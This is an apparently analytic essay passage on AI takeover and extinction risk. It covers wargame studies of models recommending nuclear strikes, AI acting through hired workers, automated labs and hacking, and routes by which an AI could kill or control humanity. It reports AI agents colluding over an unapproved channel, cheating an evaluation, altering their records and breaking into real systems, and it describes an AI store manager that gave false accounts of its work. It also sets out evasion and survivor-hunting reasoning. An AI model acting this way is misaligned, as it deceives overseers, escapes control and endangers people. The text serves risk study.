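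GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from counting games in one case and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the chance that it would do so at least once in a game would be

1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup> ≈ 28 percent

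GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent of its games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models were trying to defeat an opponent who kept escalating, while those in the larger experiment gave advice only once.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

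The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the best move under the rules. Each model saw the same nine rounds and chose the tenth move. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

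Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing makes these experiments hard to apply to a real crisis, since a model playing a game may launch because the rules reward winning and nobody dies. But a planner could also describe a real decision as a game, on purpose or by accident, and get an answer the model would otherwise have withheld.

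A real command chain also includes many people and procedures that the experiments leave out. Officers check warnings against other sensors, advisers argue, and leaders can telephone the enemy or wait for more information. The multiple-choice test did not include private negotiation or a request for more intelligence among its options. In a small sample, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options, and the models did so in 19 percent of the escalation answers, often combining options or adding conditions.

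Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same choices, so their results can't show that the models are more dangerous than human leaders. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Companies have since replaced the models in all these studies with newer ones, which may behave differently.

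The inconsistent answers are the most useful finding for judging AI advice because they matter even if the scenarios are unrealistic. An official who asked a model only once would get a confident recommendation and might never learn that asking again would have produced a different one. This inconsistency is a reason to test models repeatedly before using them in a crisis, but it is weak evidence about whether a state would ever let a model launch anything.

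### Where rules and military plans stand

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing limits on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

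The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Campaigners called it a delay. The talks concern weapons that could kill without human control, so an agreement might not cover software that only advises leaders on nuclear weapons.

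The United States is organising its armed forces to use more robots. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history".

The Pentagon wants to launch the Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'* (Weeks, 2026). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command. Officials set deadlines for the preparations two months after Hegseth's speech, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The plan makes large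 numbers of autonomous weapons more likely, but it does not put AI in charge of nuclear launch.

States have promised more on nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made statements in favour of human control. The United States and China made one jointly in November 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" in all cases, Russia said human judgement plays a decisive role, and India said nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

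The promises differ in scope. The American promise covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions, so it applies to some of the work before a launch order. China's 2025 policy paper gives people "ultimate responsibility", which could leave much of that work to machines. SIPRI finds that states do not agree on the meaning of terms such as "human control". According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Most of the promises would allow a leader to approve whatever option an AI recommended after only a few minutes' thought.

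## How much AI can do through people, laboratories and hacked systems

An AI that no army has given weapons would need another way to act physically. People who think direct control of machines adds little risk expect such an AI to do almost as well through hired people, laboratories and hacked equipment. AI systems have now used all three, mostly in tests and business experiments.

Unlike an errand, a plan to kill everyone would probably take months of physical work by many helpers or machines, steady funding, and some way to stop the people involved from recognising its purpose. Nobody has reported an AI running a project like this, even for a harmless purpose, but some cases come closer than others.

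### Hiring and persuading people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise physical jobs and pay people in cryptocurrency to do them. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) mentions dog-walking, deliveries and in-person checks.

The site found volunteers easily but had more trouble getting work done. Soon after the launch, it claimed 81,000 registered workers for only 82 active AI agents, according to Gizchina. Its totals may mean little, because Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers found only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers. Landes also describes a $40 job collecting something from a post office that drew 30 applicants but was not completed. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

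Those reports date from the site's first weeks. In a later account for the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company describes live projects that include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics firms. It hopes to learn from these projects how agents coordinate people and recover from failures.

Agents have done better when a company backed them. Andon Labs, which ran the butter-delivery test, set up a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that at a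 café Andon Labs also runs with AI, an agent recruited a barista without human help, from the job advert to the offer.

Luna also made mistakes. It mishandled the staff schedule and placed large orders the shop didn't need. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also gave false accounts of what it had done, watched its employees, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The staff had some protection because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. An AI working in secret would have to offer that security itself or find people willing to work without it.

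The alleged Gemini case involved persuasion instead of wages. According to the lawsuit, Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, came to regard the chatbot as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2025 he went to a storage site near the airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck. According to the Miami Herald, the truck was supposed to contain a humanoid robot that would become Gemini's body.

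Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that after no truck came, Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas more assignments over the next few days, which he tried to carry out, and sent him back to the storage site. He killed himself in early October.

If the allegations are true, a chatbot got a vulnerable man to travel armed to a real place and to keep trying after the first failure. That is disturbing evidence that an AI can find a willing accomplice. But the robot existed only in the story they had built together, so the man could not have completed the mission even if he had followed every instruction. The case also doesn't show that Gemini was trying to get a body, since a chatbot continuing a fictional story could produce the same messages.

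Controlled experiments on persuasion usually measure much milder effects, such as changes of opinion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement with its side were 81 percent higher than a human debater's. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to rule out chance. Changing an opinion in a short debate requires no further action, so we can't infer from these figures how many people would drive across Florida on a chatbot's instructions, or do months of work for it.

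An AI can therefore find people, hire them and manage them openly. None of these agents had to coordinate a large group while hiding the purpose of the work. The shop and café workers could also turn to a company run by people when something went wrong.

### Automated laboratories

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave an AI a much longer physical project. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, where robot arms carry samples between instruments and software runs the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they used it to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply. The method uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Each cycle worked as follows:

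1. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, with 78 different ones on each plastic plate.
2. Software checked that the designs were complete and that the robots could carry them out.
3. The robots combined the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how much protein they had made.
4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, or about 160 mixtures a day. OpenAI gives the total as more than 36,000. Each plate had room for 78 mixtures, or 37,440 in all, so OpenAI's total may include repeats. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

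Smith and colleagues call the laboratory autonomous and say that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies, but they also describe a good deal of other human work over the six months. Early results varied by more than 40 percent between identical samples, until Ginkgo's staff reformulated some of the ingredients and tested them by hand. Staff bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, although they could not find most of the enzymes for sale. They also redesigned the DNA that the reaction copied and improved how they prepared the bacterial contents.

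Partway through, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that held the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, but because these changes came all at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Even the $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes that staff handled manually. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, credits both the people and the model.

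This project lasted about as long as a dangerous one might, which makes it the best evidence so far that an AI can direct extended laboratory work. But the staff knew what the project was meant to produce, and they solved problems that GPT-5 could not have solved through the software. A customer ordering experiments remotely could ask for similar help, but would have to explain the project well enough for the staff to diagnose problems, and that explanation might reveal its purpose.

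The project also provides little evidence about whether a laboratory would stop a dangerous order. The software checks covered details such as plate layout, control samples and the volumes the robots could dispense. A harmful design could pass these checks, so they do not replace screening orders for danger. One practical limit was that GPT-5 could use only ingredients the staff had stocked.

The laboratory is only partly an example of indirect action. An AI that pays for experiments is acting indirectly, but here people had deliberately connected GPT-5 to the robots, which then carried out its designs. The case is therefore as much evidence of what an AI can do with direct control of machines as of what it could do without it.

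### Break-ins and industrial equipment

AI systems have gone furthest beyond what people intended when hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate test environments, communicated with one another through a channel that nobody had approved. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. According to METR's report, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

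Karnofsky assumed that many copies of an AI would work together against people. These agents did so without anyone telling them to, divided up the work and kept going for days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, which required no physical work. The investigators could also read the agents' records afterwards. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models themselves. Both might be impossible if an AI ran on servers it had rented under a false name.

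The incident led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Fortune (2026) reports that the company found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic later judged that the models had stayed within the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden evidence or contacted other agents. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

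A model could reach a real organisation only in runs where the test environment had accidentally left it connected to the internet. The share of those runs that went wrong may therefore have been much higher than the overall rate of three in 141,000.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed restricted data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal effects outside the tests.

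In one of Anthropic's cases, a model could have prompted people to take physical action. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records listed the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. A spam filter had stopped it, and officers learned of the tip and its AI sender only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

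None of these break-ins is known to have moved a pump, motor or valve, although attacks led by people have. In July 2026 hackers struck water utilities in several US states. Some utilities told residents to boil their water, and some switched to manual operation, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targets, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. That is about one in 500 of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. Investigators suspect groups linked to Iran, according to Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*.

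*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns. It also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider electricity supply.

Accounts of AI's part in the water attacks differ. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported on 17 August that there was no evidence the attackers had used AI (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026). Two days later, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common make of industrial controller, a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps. The agencies described the hackers as scouting targets and developing their abilities (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). Sabin reports that the same kind of controller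 played a key role in the water attacks. AI may therefore have helped, but people chose the targets, and nobody has shown that AI-written software caused any of the pressure changes.

AI agents worked more independently in another campaign that July. According to CBINEWS, attackers used a system of up to eight specialised agents to break into government email, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. The agents stole data and login details. CBINEWS does not report that they interfered with any power equipment.

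AI's ability to plan such attacks is improving. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked each to work out a complete plan of attack, with 2,520 attempts in all. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports the results:

| Models tested | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
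| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| The best US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services. The models only had to produce plans, whereas in a real plant they would also have had to cope with faulty information, alarms and operators who could switch to manual control. However, Frenos gave the models fairly simple supporting software, and its co-founder thinks better software might have improved their scores.

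An AI would also have trouble hiding physical sabotage. Customers notice when their water pressure drops, whereas data theft can go unnoticed for months. Hacked equipment can do only what it was built to do. A water pump can cut off a town's water, but it can't mix chemicals in a laboratory or carry a box. An AI might therefore be able to cause damage through hacking much sooner than it could build anything that way.

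### How indirect action compares with direct control

Physical machinery moved in only some of these cases. Ginkgo's robots carried out GPT-5's designs, with the owners' permission. Human hackers disrupted water systems and reportedly stopped a power plant, perhaps with some help from AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved computers and data. RentAHuman, the San Francisco shop and the Miami case relied on people for the physical work.

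| | Hired or persuaded people | Hacked systems | Machines people connected to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A man travelled to a site within days; a simple pickup stayed undone | OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat in four hours and attacked within a week | About 160 laboratory mixtures a day for six months |
| Reliability | Shop staff did their jobs, but the AI made scheduling and ordering errors | Up to about 90% in planning tests; no comparable figure for real equipment | 80–90% of robot tasks in controlled tests; 40% of butter deliveries by the best model |
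| Scale | Two full-time workers in the shop; tens of thousands of sign-ups online but few active agents | About 1,200 agents in contact; human hackers targeted more than 100 water systems | 480 plates in one laboratory |
| Cost | $5 to $500 an hour on RentAHuman; $100,000 to start the shop | Mostly computing, since the victims own the equipment | Robots, supplies and skilled staff, which the laboratory provided |
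| Chance of discovery | High in the shop, where everyone knew the manager was an AI | Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case; physical effects showed quickly | High, because staff worked beside the robots and had all the data |

These entries describe different tasks, so they can't show that one method is generally better. Running a shop is easier in some ways than improving a chemical process, and the butter-delivery figures come from older models. The entries on discovery are also biased, because undiscovered cases can't appear in the table.

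The laboratory's robots could handle thousands of tiny samples in the same way, and GPT-5 could use the results without giving each worker an explanation. But it still needed people to repair the process whenever something went wrong. The Physical AI Safety Institute may be right that robots will remove a human check, but in this project people still did the work that required judgement.

An AI that relied on hired people could make up for unreliable helpers by hiring spares, but that would make secrecy harder. Suppose that a plan consists of 100 errands, that each person hired has an even chance of completing one, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting something odd. If the AI hired ten people for every errand at the same time, the chance that someone completed each of the 100 errands would be

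(1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 91 percent

But it would have hired 1,000 people, and the chance that none of them reported anything would be only

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37 percent

The AI could instead hire one person at a time and replace those who failed. It would then need only about 200 people, and the chance that nobody reported anything would rise to 82 percent. But if each errand depended on the one before, and each failure took up a week, about 100 failures would delay the plan by almost two years. A robot that succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts would fail about 11 times, delaying the plan by about 11 weeks. It could not become suspicious and report anything, though its records might still reveal the plan.

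These numbers are invented, but they show what reliable robots could add even if an AI could hire as many people as it liked. With people, the AI would have to choose between working quickly and staying hidden. A long delay would matter much more if people were searching for the AI, or if a newer AI might be able to stop it.

The evidence supports the weak reading of the substitution argument, that an AI without control of machines can have some physical effects. It doesn't yet support the strong reading, that the AI's other routes would work about as well as controlling machines. It doesn't refute the strong reading either, because none of these systems is known to have attempted a long secret project. Luna was trying to run a shop, GPT-5 to make cheap protein, and OpenAI's agents to do well on a test. A future model with better judgement and a reason to hide might do much better, and the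 behaviour of OpenAI's agents is a reason not to assume that large groups of AIs couldn't organise themselves.

### A test that could settle the question

The most useful observation would be an AI completing a long physical project through people who did not know what the project was for. Researchers could test this safely with a harmless project that required dozens of separate jobs, such as building and installing a weather station. They might give the AI a budget and several months to find suppliers, hire people to make and assemble parts, and deal with late deliveries and pieces that did not fit.

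The workers would agree beforehand to take part in research without learning what they were making. Researchers would watch every message and payment and could stop the project at any time. They would not help the AI, because help from Ginkgo's staff had made GPT-5 hard to judge. At the end they would ask each worker what the project had been for, and record how many had guessed, asked awkward questions or given up.

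A human manager should attempt the same project with the same budget, to show how much of any failure was due to the AI. When robots become capable enough, researchers could also let the AI use robots and compare the results. Epoch AI has proposed a similar comparison, which would estimate how long the same technology would take with and without robots. Running the projects would replace some of those estimates with measurements.

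Suppose the AI finished 18 of 20 projects with robots and 17 of 20 with hired people, in about the same time. Withholding robots would then seem to offer little protection against projects of that size. If it finished 18 with robots but only 3 with people, having to rely on people would look like a real obstacle, at least for that model. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because later models might succeed where current ones failed.

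An AI that managed to have a weather station built might still fail to have a weapon built in the same way. Dangerous materials attract more scrutiny than sensors and metal poles, and strangers with no reason to trust their employer may be more suspicious than volunteers in a study. Researchers could measure part of that difference by giving some workers harmless clues that the project was not what it seemed and counting how many stopped or told someone.

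## Which routes could kill everyone, and what machinery each needs

An AI that could carry out a long secret project would still need one capable of killing everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND looked for such a project in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They assumed an AI that wanted human extinction and considered whether it could succeed. They did not estimate how likely an AI was to want this.

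Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The three researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario involving nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. Failing to find one would not prove the hypothesis, since an AI might use a method that nobody had examined.

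The team thought an AI would need four things. The objective of killing everyone, control of key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people matter from the start. The fourth, the ability to survive without people, becomes essential once society begins to collapse, because the AI would still have to kill the survivors.

Multiplying the chances of meeting each of the four requirements could badly understate the danger, because they are probably not independent. An AI clever enough to deceive people for years would also be more likely to gain control of machinery. If each requirement had an even chance of being met, multiplying would give only about a 6 percent chance of meeting all four (0.5<sup>4</sup>), but the true chance could be much higher.

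### Nuclear weapons

The nine nuclear-armed states have a little over 12,000 warheads. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so if an AI spread the warheads evenly, each would have to cover

150,000,000 ÷ 12,000 = 12,500 square kilometres

A typical warhead would flatten buildings over roughly 100 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of that area. Fallout, cold and hunger would therefore have to cause most of the deaths, and Vermeer's team concluded that these would probably leave survivors too. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

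Famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Suppose world food production fell to 5 percent of normal and people needed 70 percent of normal consumption to live. If the food were distributed to keep as many people alive as possible, about 7 percent of humanity, or more than 500 million people, would survive. For hunger to kill everyone, food production would have to fall almost to zero everywhere, including in fishing communities, and stay there until stored food ran out.

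Some experts are less confident that people would survive. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that a commission of *The Lancet*, the medical journal, assessed 17 threats to health and gave two of them "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious AI, including its use to create bioweapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The commission considered both improbable. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because an event can have the potential to kill everyone even if it would most likely leave survivors.

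Neither group could check its judgement against experience. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require events that have been very rare in history or have never happened.

The machinery for a nuclear war already exists. According to The Sociable, Vermeer's team expected that an AI seizing control of it would do so through computers. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that the team thought strict safeguards would "at present" prevent AI from causing a launch, but this could change if armed forces brought AI into launch decisions.

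Firing every warhead would be much harder than starting a war. Most warheads are in storage, so crews would have to fit them to missiles or load them onto aircraft. An AI could deceive leaders and crews about the reason, but it could hardly hide that they were preparing nuclear weapons. Afterwards it would need some way to reach and kill the survivors, and the war would have destroyed the military bases, factories and power lines it had used.

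### Disease and the last survivors

Vermeer's team took engineered disease more seriously. It thought that designers could probably achieve nearly 100 percent lethality and that an AI could spread such a disease quickly around the world. The team could not determine whether extinction would be likely, but did not rule it out.

The difficulty is that "nearly everyone" still leaves a great many people. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the numbers are:

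| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even the last row might not mean extinction.

A deadlier disease would not solve the AI's problem. Let *f* be the fraction of people who become infected and *d* the fraction of those who die. The number of survivors is

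8.2 billion × (1 − *f* × *d*)

Even if the disease killed everyone it infected (*d* = 1), infecting 99.9 percent of people would leave 8.2 million alive. They would be on remote islands, in polar research stations, on ships and in communities that had closed themselves off when they heard about the disease. The worse the disease looked, the harder people would try to avoid strangers.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project on threats to humanity, who thought that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing almost everyone would be difficult.

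Some people who worry about AI takeover doubt that disease alone could kill everyone yet. In one online debate, a participant thought a disease might kill more than 90 percent of humanity, but that killing 99 percent or more would probably be impossible until robots were about as capable as people. On that view, at least 1 percent of humanity, or 82 million people, would probably survive such an attack today. Another participant doubted that a disease would kill even 90 percent, because governments facing extinction would rush out vaccines and accept measures they had refused during COVID-19, and other AI systems would help detect the threat.

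The need for robots therefore depends on the stage of the plan. In the team's analysis, an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. While society is still working, the AI could use people, some of whom might do ordinary laboratory or delivery work without knowing its purpose. ABC News notes that people, rather than an autonomous AI, would oversee and carry out the biological attack in the study. Once most people were dead, hardly anyone would be left to hire and the survivors would have good reason to distrust unexplained requests, so only machines could do the remaining work.

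Those machines would have to find people, travel to them, enter shelters and keep working for a long time. Suppose 820,000 survivors lived in 16,400 groups of 50. If machines found and killed 99 percent of the groups, 164 groups would remain, with 8,200 people. A second search with the same success rate would leave about two groups, and a third would probably leave none. A robot force that could repair itself and keep searching might therefore kill everyone even if its first attack did not. But the groups that escaped the first search would tend to be the best hidden, so later searches would probably find less than 99 percent of those that remained.

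The survivors might also die out without any robots. A group of 50 people could lose its harvest, run out of medicine or have too few children. If there were 100 such groups and each had only a 5 percent chance of lasting, the chance that all of them failed would be

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.6 percent

This assumes the groups fail independently. A long global winter could ruin all their harvests at once, which would make extinction much more likely. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon also warn that a population large enough to recover could still be very vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

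### Heating the planet

According to Vermeer, ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people would move to places that remained habitable, even if that meant the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

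Three hundred million tonnes is less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, but making that much over ten years would still mean producing about 82,000 tonnes every day. An AI would need chemical plants, raw materials, electricity, storage and transport on that scale, and it would have to hide the work from international monitors.

People could unknowingly do much of this work. Employees in a chemical plant often don't know what a customer will do with the product, and companies that already had the workers would not need robots. But the AI would also have to deceive suppliers, inspectors and investors, who would wonder who was buying so much of the product. Scientists who measure the atmosphere could detect the gases once they escaped, and the planet would take years to heat up, giving people time to find the plants and shut them down.

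Of the three routes, heating the planet requires the most machinery before the attack and probably the least afterwards. If nobody stopped it in time, it would be the only route that did not require a search for survivors, because the heat would also reach islands and closed communities. Some people might live for a while in cooled shelters, but they would depend on a failing industry for power and food.

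The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. But it was unclear what AI would add, since a human organisation with enough money and secrecy might be able to do the same.

| Route | Machinery needed to begin | Machinery needed to finish | What people might supply unknowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Existing weapons and command networks | Machines to reach people outside the areas of destruction | A launch in response to a false warning, though they would know they were using nuclear weapons |
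| Engineered disease | Laboratory equipment and transport | Mobile, durable robots to reach isolated groups | Some laboratory work and deliveries, but not the search for survivors |
| Extreme heating | Chemical industry on a huge scale | Probably little, apart from what keeps the AI running | Much of the production, if inspectors also believed the false explanation |

Vermeer writes that none of the three extinction routes his team studied could happen by accident. Critch's production web could kill people without anyone intending it, and the team's analysis does not refute that account.

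### Using several methods together

An attacker could combine routes. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon suggest that a disease would not need to be as lethal if the attacker also used nuclear weapons against the places where people survived. That would leave fewer people for robots to find, but missiles are useful only against survivors whose location is known. The weapons and their communications would also have to keep working after their crews had died or fled.

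*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a larger attack that combines biological weapons, nuclear strikes on bunkers and swarms of drones. It argues that an AI would first need a robot economy about as large as the present world economy, with data centres that could survive retaliation. The AI might build this economy underground to keep it secret, but would then have no sunlight for power.

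An economy of that size would be extremely hard to hide. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. A hidden economy using a hundredth as much would give off about 200 gigawatts of heat, roughly the electrical output of 200 large nuclear reactors, and satellites might detect it. An AI might not need secrecy if people built the robots openly for their own purposes.

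### Taking control before killing anyone

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory argues that the RAND team started from the wrong kind of attack, because those who take power seldom do so by killing everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country then surrendered.

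An AI might likewise win control by showing that resistance was hopeless, or by manipulating the media so that people did not resist. It could steal money and hire people for whatever physical work it needed. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. In a comment below the article, the Observatory suggests that such an AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or get a few people to build weapons by giving them a false reason.

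The Dutch example is weaker than the percentage suggests. The Netherlands had already fought for several days, a large army was occupying it, and most people expected to live if they surrendered. An AI could also promise to spare people, but it would need something like that army to make them obey. The rest of the occupation supports the argument better. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with the help of Dutch records and police. Thousands survived in hiding, so even control of a country and its officials did not let the occupiers reach everyone. But they had only five years, and an AI might have far longer.

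Control over people would also mean that the AI did not need robots when it took power. It would still need them to finish the killing, because the last people helping it would themselves be alive. But it could tell people to build robots for mining or transport and later use those robots against people. The robots would be ordinary industrial goods, so the AI would not have to deceive anyone about what they were.

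A very patient AI might cause extinction by preventing births, without a final attack. If every generation were half the size of the one before, 8.2 billion people would shrink to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. This would require lasting control over where people lived and whether they had children, but not robots that could storm bunkers.

The weakness in such a plan is that control must last. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of overthrowing the AI, its chance of remaining in power for 1,000 years would be

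0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.004 percent

With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, it would be 37 percent. An AI that grew stronger as people grew weaker might reduce the yearly risk almost to zero, which would give it as much time as it needed.

The argument doesn't change the RAND team's numbers, but it undermines the conclusion that it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction. The numbers measure how hard it would be to kill everyone in a sudden attack on a world that can still defend itself. For an AI that had already taken over, killing the last survivors would be a slow, practical task, and most of the difficulty would lie in the takeover. The AI would still have to be able to maintain itself without people before the last of them died, so taking over does not remove the team's fourth requirement.

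Some readers thought the Observatory had been unfair. One commenter replied that the RAND team had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, that loss of control was a different subject, and that they wanted a concrete example of a method the team had missed. That request is reasonable, but supporters of the argument have found it hard to meet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to AI development, wrote in September 2026 that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismisses such scenarios as "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. The companies may well benefit, but that doesn't affect whether an AI in control of humanity could kill everyone.

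A more serious gap is why the AI would want to kill everyone. The Observatory writes that extinction could follow "if desired", and the RAND team assumed that desire from the start. An AI with permanent control would no longer have to fear people switching it off, which is one of the main reasons it might have had for killing them. In a comment on *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that extinction is unlikely even after a takeover by a misaligned AI. He suggests that the AI might care about people a little, or might have reasons to keep them alive as part of a bargain with others who care about them. These are guesses about AIs that do not yet exist, and if they are wrong, the defeated population would have little protection.

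### Microscopic machines

An AI could also use machines too small to see instead of robots. The protein machines in Yudkowsky's scenario start out as tools for building better ones, but they could also be weapons that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill people. The AI would need a laboratory and perhaps a few helpers to make the first batch, but no factories or drones after that.

Copying makes the idea frightening because the numbers grow so quickly. A typical bacterium has a mass of about 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms. If a machine of that size doubled 77 times, the total mass would be

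2<sup>77</sup> × 10<sup>−15</sup> ≈ 150 million kilograms

This is about one kilogram for every square kilometre of land. At one doubling a day, it would take 11 weeks.

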